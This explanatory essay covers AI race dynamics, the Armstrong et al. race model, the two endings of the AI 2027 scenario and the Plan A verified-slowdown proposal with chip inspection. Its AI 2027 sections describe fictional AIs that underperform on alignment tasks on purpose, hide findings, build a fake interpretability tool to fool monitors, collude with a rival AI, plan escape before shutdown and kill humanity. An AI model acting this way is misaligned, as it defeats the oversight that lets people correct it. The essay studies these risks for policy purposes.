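# Alternatives to racing and to a single centralised slowdown in AI development

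## Racing, centralised slowdown and why people look for other options

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its day. Very few organisations can do this, mainly because it takes so much compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, multiples of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, put this year's spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2 percent of US economic output. It also found that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. Developers need chips both to train a model and to run it afterwards, which is called inference. A company with a large stock of chips can train a model and then run a great many copies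 of it.

Those copies can work on AI itself. Much of the argument about pace depends on this automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems, because each improvement could hasten the next. Takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to AI far beyond human ability, and nobody knows how long it would last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, puts it at perhaps a year or two. By the end, the world could be under the control of a superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task. Even a nimble and competent government would have trouble keeping up. The worst outcome most of these writers have in mind is a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals people did not intend gain lasting power over humanity.

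Public debate about AI development tends to offer two options. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible, with little spent on safety, because a rival might otherwise get ahead. Centralised slowdown means slowing AI by putting frontier development under one project or authority. *AI 2027* has an ending for each, and Astral Codex Ten says an uncontrolled takeoff probably leads to "oligarchy or extinction". People who look for other options mostly accept the case against racing but also distrust centralised slowdown.

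### Who is competing in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field, and Meta and SpaceXAI also have models near the top. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three champions with China's "rotating cast of dozens", of which the best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Measured in time, Chinese developers trail by roughly seven or eight months. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag since 2023 has averaged seven months and has always been between four and 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. Positions shift quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The gap looks far smaller when measured in performance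 scores. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 percent, and a Stanford report quoted by Futurism gave 2.7 percent for March. But a small difference in score can take months to close. In another Epoch AI comparison, a gap of 8 points, around 5 percent of a leading model's score, corresponded to a lag of four months.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal argument about racing, models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

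Each team has three possible payoffs. It gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, the degree to which a team minds a rival's success. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Much of the political argument for racing amounts to a claim that e is high. Anthropic, for example, argued that democracies must lead in AI and described a possible 2028 in which authoritarian regimes shape the rules and the best models enable "automated repression at scale". For someone who thinks that outcome would be nearly as bad as a disaster, e is close to 1.

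Now take two teams, each of which knows how capable the other is. Call the leader's advantage in capability L, and suppose that the leader has set its safety at s. The team behind can do one of two things:

- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the team behind gets s × (1 − e).
- It can cut its precautions and win. To overcome a deficit of L it must go just below s − L, and since it now wins, its payoff is also just below s − L.

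Accepting defeat is the better choice, or at least no worse, as long as s × (1 − e) ≥ s − L. Multiplying out and cancelling s from both sides leaves s × e ≤ L, or s ≤ L / e. The leader's own payoff is simply s, so it wants as much safety as it can have without tempting its rival. It therefore chooses

s = L / e, or 1 if L / e is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same expression, for any number of teams, with L as the gap between the top two.

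With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The rival has no reason to undercut the leader at that point, because doing so is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, the same as accepting defeat (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If enmity is halved to 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. The rival minds losing less, so the leader has less to fear from it, even though nobody has become more capable or more careful by temperament.

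Nobody can measure L or e for real developers in these units, so the percentages are not forecasts. The formula is more useful for sorting remedies into three kinds: those that raise L, those that lower e, and those that stop the teams from choosing s freely.

### What the model recommends

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* already advises extending the US lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks". In the model, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 helps exactly as much as halving the enmity. Washington has been acting to widen the lead, and a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to people familiar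 with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) projects that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

The lead that matters in the model is the one between the top two teams. In late 2026 both are American, so chip controls on China don't affect the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. A measure that widens the lead may also make the rival more hostile. If a blockade raises the lead, L, from 0.2 to 0.3 and the hostility, e, from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

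A country can also widen its lead by pooling its compute. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that success depends more on the compute inside a single project than on a nation's total. By its pre-2026 figures, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. The US and China can both pool compute, and China has plenty to pool because its compute is spread over so many developers.

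Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Sharing the benefits changes the payoffs directly. In the worked example, a rival's success is worth 0.5 to the loser. If the winner promises a share of the gains large enough to raise that to 0.75, enmity halves and the danger falls from 60 percent to 20 percent. But the loser has to believe that the owner of the most powerful technology in the world will keep the promise afterwards, when nobody may be able to enforce it.

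The remaining remedy is an enforced minimum level of safety. The paper mentions agreements to move teams away from the equilibrium but doesn't work one out, though its rules are enough to show what a minimum would do. If the lead stays at 0.2 and the enmity at 0.5, but neither team may go below a safety of 0.6, the rival can no longer undercut a leader who chooses 0.8, because it would have to drop below 0.6 to win. So the leader chooses 0.8, well above the minimum, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent, however hostile the teams are to each other. This is a strong argument for minimum standards, but it depends entirely on both teams complying. A rival that can cheat undetected is in the same position as one under no rule, which is why Plan A, the proposal that the Astral Codex Ten post introduces, puts so much effort into letting the US and China inspect each other's data centres.

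### Why knowing more can make things worse

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own; teams that know only their own; and teams that know everyone's. They find, in a result they call surprising, that teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with the maximum enmity of 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 2.

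| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little from reducing its safety precautions, since doing so probably won't change who wins and will certainly make its own AI more dangerous if it does win. When two teams know they are level, L / e is close to zero and the smallest reduction decides the race, so each has reason to make it. Knowing the standings also lets a team that is far ahead be more careful, but on average the added danger in close races outweighs this benefit.

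In this example, the danger when teams know only their own capability falls between the other two cases. Only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Private knowledge is safer than full openness here, but the reverse holds where enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a great deal.

The danger comes from information about who is ahead, which developers already advertise through public rankings, and not from transparency in general. Information about whether a rival is keeping to an agreed minimum reduces the danger, because the minimum can't be enforced without it. The paper also concedes in a footnote that secrecy gets in the way of the trust that agreements need.

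The paper lists several simplifications in its model. Real teams have only a rough idea of each other's capabilities, dislike some rivals more than others, are unsure how safe their own precautions make them, and adjust step by step, whereas the model goes straight to the equilibrium. Other omissions matter more for policy. In the model, safety only puts a developer at a disadvantage, whereas a real developer whose product misbehaves may lose customers. A given level of safety never becomes easier to achieve, so there is no benefit in delaying for research, which is the main purpose of a slowdown. The model also leaves out governments and the public, so the people who would suffer the disaster cannot act to prevent it. Success is worth 1 to the winner regardless of how the winner uses it.

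### Two objections to centralised slowdown

Without that last reservation, the model seems to strongly support centralisation. Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row of the table, though there are exceptions when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging groups to merge. If all of them merged, the single remaining project would have nobody to race and every reason to be careful.

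The objection to a single project is that somebody controls it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier development, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four courses of action. One is a US National Project, in which the American government races to develop advanced AI and establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They say such a project could impose safeguards centrally and limit how many people have access to dangerous systems, and they rate the risk of misuse as low. But they list "authoritarian power grabs" among the failures it would have to avoid. They rate as high the risks of war, of losing control of the AI, and of a bad lock-in, in which harmful values or a harmful regime become permanent.

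These ratings are the judgement of two people who openly favour an international halt, so they deserve some discount. Their ratings of the halt itself are harder to dismiss. They rate its risk of misuse, war and loss of control as low but its risk of lock-in as middling, and any body powerful enough to stop AI development everywhere is a reason for concern.

Defenders of centralisation fairly reply that racing also concentrates power, in a single winner that nobody elected. A government project at least starts out under laws and a legislature. How reassuring that is depends on whether the laws still bind the project once it has AI that no other institution can match, and on whether the project slows down at all. Barnett and Scher's version doesn't slow down, because it centralises domestic development in order to race other countries. A government that has gathered the country's chips in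 one place while a foreign rival is close behind would obviously be tempted to run them at full capacity.

The other objection also concerns the rival abroad, since a slowdown fails if developers outside it carry on. In Plan A's scenario, as Astral Codex Ten recounts it, the American government holds back from a slowdown because analysts keep warning that if the US slows down alone, China will continue and gain a dangerous strategic advantage.

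The race model only partly supports the analysts. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, as before, the leader would normally choose a safety level of 0.4, and the danger would be 60 percent. Again extending the paper, we can ask what happens if the leader publicly commits to a higher level while the rival stays free to choose. If the leader commits to 0.5, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.3, and it will, because accepting defeat is worth only 0.25 to it. The danger then rises to about 70 percent. If the leader commits to 0.6, the rival still wins, and the danger returns to about 60 percent. If the leader commits to 1, the rival can win with a level just under 0.8, and the danger falls to about 20 percent. In this example, a small unilateral commitment increases the danger, whereas full restraint reduces it but loses the leader the race. Few governments would accept that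 outcome, and full restraint would achieve less with several rivals behind the leader, since they would go on racing each other.

How soon a slowdown would run into this problem depends on how long outsiders need to catch up. Seven or eight months is the natural first guess for China, but some outsiders are closer. Since January, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones in Epoch AI's data, and no central authority can recall a file that is already on thousands of computers. However, an overall ranking can overstate a model's abilities in the areas that matter most. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world just after its release, but British and American government testers found it significantly below the newest frontier models on their preliminary tests of hacking ability at that time (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

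Today's lag may also be a poor guide to how long the US could slow down without being overtaken. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the US through smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation can help a follower catch up quickly, but it helps much less in overtaking a leader that has stopped. Some evidence suggests that the American part is substantial. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved, according to one of the unnamed sources in The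 Business Times. If Chinese companies generally depend on American models in this way, their progress would slow along with American progress, and a slowdown limited to the US could last much longer than eight months before anyone overtook American companies. But if Z.ai is an exception, such a slowdown could last only about eight months.

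## The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a race to superintelligence might go, with two possible endings. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers. In one ending, the leading American company races on. In the other, it stops to make its AI safe, and the US government merges the country's main AI companies into a single project to protect its lead.

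### Up to the vote

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its models to help build the next. China gathers its best researchers under DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, and in February 2027 it steals OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. With 300,000 copies running at about 50 times human speed, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. It has 20 percent of the world's AI compute, while DeepCent has 10 percent and is two months behind.

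Agent-4 doesn't have the goals OpenBrain wanted. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and outside a few easily checked areas, the training process couldn't distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. So Agent-4 cares about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and treats its other instructions as an annoyance. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

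OpenBrain's safety researchers gather three kinds of evidence:

- When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks (work on making AI pursue the intended goals). Noise ought to make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been using some of its ability to do badly on purpose.
- Probes that read the model's internal activity pick up thoughts about deception and takeover, sometimes during work that has nothing to do with either. But the probes also give false alarms.
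- The team deliberately builds misaligned models and finds that the company's methods wouldn't reliably detect or correct them. That shows OpenBrain could miss the problem, but not that Agent-4 has it.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design something less capable but easier to understand. Their opponents call the evidence against Agent-4 circumstantial and warn that DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is close behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. The CEO suggests a compromise that adds safety training and monitoring with almost no loss of speed. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

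### The race ending

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is as misaligned as before. It designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5, deployed in November 2027, is better at corporate politics than any group of humans. It builds a fake tool for reading AI thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but always reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers major concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees not to pause.

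The following month is probably the last in which people could have kept control, though they feel very optimistic at the time. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case about America in Beijing. Both countries let AI run special zones full of factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the two misaligned AIs, though it is supposed to serve everyone. It waits to attack, because attacking too early is the main risk it still faces. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

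### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the committee first locks the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, so they have to write to each other in English. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate older copies and ask each of them the same questions about its past work. The copies contradict each other. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 has largely worked out how networks like itself function, and has hidden this so that it could control its successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

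The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, and OpenBrain avoids training that reasoning to look good. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its thoughts and would notice any serious plotting. It is also much less useful, speeding up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The researchers try many training methods, read the resulting models' thoughts to see which goals took hold, and by January 2028 have Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. Humans can't fully follow Safer-3, but Safer-2 can, and from then on each model oversees the next. Safer-4, a superintelligence, arrives in April.

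That is only about six months after the vote, so the slowdown is a short detour. Some of the alignment team beg for more time when Safer-4 appears, but they don't get it because DeepCent is close behind.

### Who gains authority

The slowdown narrows OpenBrain's lead. To protect it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The rivals' bosses cooperate in return for positions in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's. DeepCent still catches up in December, but the extra compute lets OpenBrain pull ahead again by February.

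The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. It controls the Spec, the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules, and any change needs the full committee's approval. Its formal orders outrank those of any individual in the project. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, which makes it hard for one member to use a superintelligence to plot against the others.

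These are sensible safeguards, but they mainly protect the members from each other. During the 2028 election, an opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. The committee does give both major parties equal access to AI advice, partly out of idealism and partly for fear of whistleblowers. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this arrangement can't last, and that the committee must eventually either give up its power or use the AI to subvert democracy. They consider both plausible. The main objection to a single project, that somebody controls it, therefore applies even in the hopeful ending.

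### The bargain with the Chinese AI

China doesn't slow down. Its leaders fear that DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, so they choose a safety method that reduces performance only slightly, but the method fails. In December 2027, American and Chinese diplomats discuss pausing development, merging their research or setting up an international inspectorate. They agree on none of these, because neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither trusts the technical checks to expose cheating.

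In July 2028 the Chinese model, DeepCent-2, secretly approaches Safer-4. It admits that it is misaligned and does not care about China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Under the terms, Safer-4, the more powerful of the two, gets most of the resources in space and freedom to do what it wants on Earth, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. For a few percent more, DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government.

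Since neither AI trusts the other, they design a new one, again called Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce the deal. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. America and China then replace their old chips at the same pace. A side that backed out when the replacement was 30 percent complete would have to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as everything the other side has, and its odds would get worse as the replacement continued.

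Safer-4 tells the White House about the full deal, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only the cover story, the peace treaty that the public sees. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's response to pro-democracy protests. A bloodless coup leads to elections and eventually to a world government under obvious American control.

Both endings therefore rely on much the same bargain between AIs. The second turns out better because Safer-4 is aligned, though its makers cannot be sure of that. AIs did most of the work on the safety case and the tests, and the alignment team knows it would discover a mistake too late. The bargain is also not a model for diplomacy, because it depends on China's own AI betraying China, and no Chinese government would knowingly sign such a deal.

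### Why there are two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither ending, though they think slowing down was the better vote. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," they write in the foreword. They wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, with no particular outcome in mind. For the slowdown ending, they looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland, in *Footnotes*, call this more difficult because they needed a good outcome from "a rather difficult situation". The slowdown ending is best read as a conditional forecast of how success would probably come about if it did, and doesn't imply that success is likely.

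In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, Lifland, a co-author, said the team included a second ending to show what success might look like and which decisions would matter most. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident of disaster than they were, and hoped two endings would appeal to a wider audience.

He also said the team spent some time looking for a good ending that would still work if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment, but had trouble writing one that seemed realistic. A longer slowdown needed geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to believe. Their failure reflects how they saw the world in 2025, but it is weak evidence about what governments can do. The same group's later scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends a verified slowdown shared by many developers.

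### MIRI's criticism

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) admires the scenario but believes only one of its endings. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay that gives his own views rather than the institute's, he calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and says the other contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". His main reasons are these:

- Agent-4 would foresee that a committee might shut it down. It would escape its data centres beforehand and prepare a response to any shutdown.
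- National leaders would treat misalignment as a management problem that calls for better oversight, and wouldn't see the need for a fundamentally different kind of AI.
- If one country went back to weaker models, the other would overtake it. If both paused, enthusiasts would take the models to other countries and carry on there.
- Researchers who select models for seeming safe may simply end up with models that are good at seeming safe.

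The last point is a particular problem for Safer-2, because its developers create it by reading the thoughts of successive models and adjusting the training until those thoughts look right.

AI 2027 acknowledges in an appendix that its slowdown ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and depends on luck and on "virtuous people winning power struggles". When AXRP's interviewer asked whether humanity gets luckier than it should in that ending, co-author Eli Lifland agreed.

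Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that Agent-4 has a reason not to escape. It expects OpenBrain to let it design the next model, so it has a lot to lose if anyone notices it leaving. Harms replies that the events of the slowdown ending are what should make it leave. The disagreement depends on how likely Agent-4 thinks it is to be caught, and nobody knows much about that. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that they could be wrong, and that such a capable AI might well never be caught in the first place.

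Harms also differs on what success would require. To him, only a global moratorium seems likely to work, though he considers one extremely hard to achieve. He thinks humanity would probably be safe if it reached 2050 without handing the planet over to AI. So he and the authors agree that a few months is dangerously short.

### How the forecast has held up

It is too early to grade the endings, but Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, have graded its predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. In July they raised the figure to about 75 percent after a preliminary look at newer data.

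| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its domestic rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. A simple mean of all 15 gave 75 percent even in February, but seven of them were about compute, so the authors preferred to average by category.

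In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75 percent, between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. Both ranges assume a constant pace, but in February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay progress somewhat.

Some shortfall was predictable, because the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Harms warned in 2025 that the story was too smooth, because it left out wars, tariffs and other shocks, which cause more delay than lucky breaks can make up for. The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late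 2029 to mid-2028. The project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again that summer.

Most other forecasters instead underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public all expected AI to advance more slowly than it did.

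Of the predictions AI 2027 got wrong, the size of the leading company's lead matters most for the endings. OpenBrain can stop for a while partly because its American rivals are months behind. The AI Futures Project noted in its grading that the real companies were at most about two months apart. A leader that stopped alone for as long as OpenBrain does would probably fall behind a domestic competitor before the government had finished negotiating a merger, and it would be much less obvious which company the others should merge into.

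## Plan A: a verified slowdown shared by many developers

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a policy, unlike the earlier *AI 2027*, which was an attempt at prediction. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the US and China agree to slow AI research and let each other check compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project calls this policy Plan A and describes it as the least bad plan it currently knows of.

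Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, explained the plan at length in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from late July. The main events are these:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China make the deal. Developers stop training new models for about six months while the two governments set up inspections and monitoring. |
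| Early 2030s | Training resumes at a controlled pace. |
| Around 2035 | AI matches the best human experts in almost every profession, and work on anything more capable stops. |
| 2040 | After years of safety research, governments allow development to continue to superintelligence. |

The dates are provisional. Kokotajlo would lengthen the halt if safety research went badly, and Astral Codex Ten would wait until 2100 if trustworthy AIs advised waiting that long. During the halt around 2035, companies can still copy and deploy their expert-level models, so daily life continues to change very fast.

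### Who would be in charge

Under Plan A, each government regulates its own AI companies, and because those companies publish their research, every other government can see what they are doing. The misunderstanding that bothers Kokotajlo most is that the plan sets up a global regulator. In his example, a Chinese company starts work on AI that learns continually on the job, which could make the AI far more capable and also break existing safety methods. Foreign scientists and rival companies would notice almost at once. If the Chinese regulator didn't step in, the US government could complain, bargain or threaten tariffs, much as it does in other disputes.

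Astral Codex Ten describes a tidier arrangement, in which the US and China jointly raise a ceiling on how capable any model may be. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train models up to that ceiling and sell them worldwide. Either way, many developers reach the frontier. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the authors as wanting "multiple companies across multiple countries" to advance slowly and safely.

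This spreads power among companies much more widely than the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which one American project holds half the world's compute. But two governments would decide who gets chips and how capable AI may become, while the rest join as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The AI Futures Project has run about ten war games that start with both governments informally agreed on something like Plan A. These went better on average than its usual exercises, but Kokotajlo recalls one in which the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

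Kokotajlo still thinks Plan A would protect against dictatorship better than any other plan that builds superhuman AI. A would-be dictator needs an army of AIs that nobody else can match, and would prefer to keep their real instructions secret. The plan's principles would make both much harder.

### The four principles

Plan A has four principles: buy time, publish all research, spread AI widely and keep progress reversible.

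More time reduces the danger of losing control of AI. Kokotajlo thinks that a few months, which is all OpenBrain takes in *AI 2027*, would probably be too short. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could hide its goals until it no longer needed to, so testing wouldn't reveal every failure. Developers might have to abandon their work and start again several times. Safe methods may also require more compute. An AI that reasons in readable English might need, say, five times as much as one that reasons in a form nobody can read. A company can accept that disadvantage if it has years to spare, but not in a close race.

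Astral Codex Ten argues for completing Plan A within a decade or two, because agreements eventually break down, hidden chips keep running, and better technology may one day let a university laboratory train a dangerous AI. Safety before 2040 also depends partly on containing the AIs in heavily guarded data centres.

The principle of total research transparency is meant mainly to expose hidden agendas and hidden dangers. Data centres that train models would publish live activity logs, so anyone could see how a company built its AI and what values it was trying to instil. Customers' conversations would stay private, and so would the trained models, since a terrorist with a copy could remove its safeguards. Kokotajlo mentions an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude was more likely to recommend a job when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. A small bias like that, repeated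 over millions of conversations, could swing an election without anybody noticing.

Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough without full publication. Kokotajlo replies that a company could misbehave for a month between an auditor's visits, or pass off dangerous training as harmless safety research to a non-expert auditor. The war games give his view a little support. In one, governments limited the compute for AI development without requiring publication. Safety research made little progress, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. But he thinks full publication is perhaps the part of the plan least likely to happen.

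In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams tend to take greater risks when they can see who is ahead, which is a reason for caution about publishing research. Publication would show everyone who is ahead, but it would also expose anyone who broke the rules. Better enforcement probably matters more while the deal lasts. If the deal collapsed, each side would know how close its rival was.

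Spreading AI widely is meant to prevent both monopoly and war. If one to three companies take over most of the world's work, their owners gain enormous power at home, and countries without superintelligence may fear that they will soon lose their economies and the value of their nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo expects wide access to follow mostly from slower, public research. At a more ordinary pace, rivals can read the leading company's methods and catch up, but when AI is improving itself at full speed, a company six months ahead may be impossible to stop.

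The last principle, reversibility, addresses a danger that the slowdown creates. Companies would keep building data centres during the deal, so they could race much faster than before if it broke down. In Kokotajlo's example, developers who are a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. He therefore wants the terms to provide for destroying the new compute if the deal fails.

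### Checking for secret training

The US and China don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both would like to cheat. It relies on controlling chips, which are easier to count than ideas. The steps are roughly these:

1. Each government declares all its large data centres, how many AI chips they hold and how many more its factories are making. The declarations leave out laptops and small companies' servers, which are too weak for rapid progress.
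2. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design them, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, can make them. These firms sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides check the shipments.
3. Investigators trace older chips. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest.
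4. Owners move the chips to licensed sites, where inspectors from the other country can visit and count them.
5. Engineers fit devices that confirm that data centres serving customers aren't also training models. New data centres for training publish their logs.

Inspections could begin straight away because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, they need no new technology, only access to the buildings. Kokotajlo says inspectors could touch the chips to check that they were cold and switched off. Keeping the chips off would be extremely expensive because they would earn nothing. He estimates that a crash programme to build better monitoring would take six to 18 months, that the first equipment would cost several billion dollars, and that each new data centre would cost 0.1 to 1 percent more.

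Smuggling could undermine efforts to trace chips. If Chinese companies have smuggled in chips that the Chinese government can't locate, it can't prove that it isn't hiding them, even if it sincerely wants a deal. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce America's export controls properly or repeal them.

The devices in step 5 can slow training much more than inference by limiting how fast each rack of chips sends data. Racks that train a model together have to exchange enormous updates, whereas racks that answer customers mostly send text. For a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), a full update is a terabyte if each parameter takes up one byte. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one update, and training normally needs a great many. The limit would hardly affect most conversations, though it would be awkward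 for services that produce video.

A cheat could use training methods that compress updates and exchange them rarely, so the plan adds another check. Devices called network taps record the traffic, and a separate computer reruns a random sample to see whether an approved model produced the recorded answers. If it reruns one computation in a thousand, a cheat who runs 1,000 forbidden computations has a 37 percent chance of escaping detection. With 5,000, the chance is under 1 percent. But whoever controls the checking computer may learn trade secrets or read customers' messages.

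Much of this equipment is at an early stage. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price, but expects that taps on the much heavier traffic inside will have to be introduced gradually. Amodo, the engineering firm behind *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is building a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia chips. A frontier data centre has thousands of racks, and no pilot has yet been tested against a government determined to defeat it.

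Some critics object that controlling chips would mean a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the rules to American controls on drugs like Xanax and Adderall, whose factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. The comparison seems fair only as long as dangerous AI requires a giant data centre rather than a few ordinary computers.

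### How much could stay hidden

Kokotajlo estimates that "effectively like 1%" of the compute useful for AI is outside large data centres. Astral Codex Ten cites a figure of 1.5 percent from the plan's supplement on covert projects, but this is the share of existing chips that the two governments would fail to trace. Both are estimates of how well a search would go, and nobody has yet attempted one.

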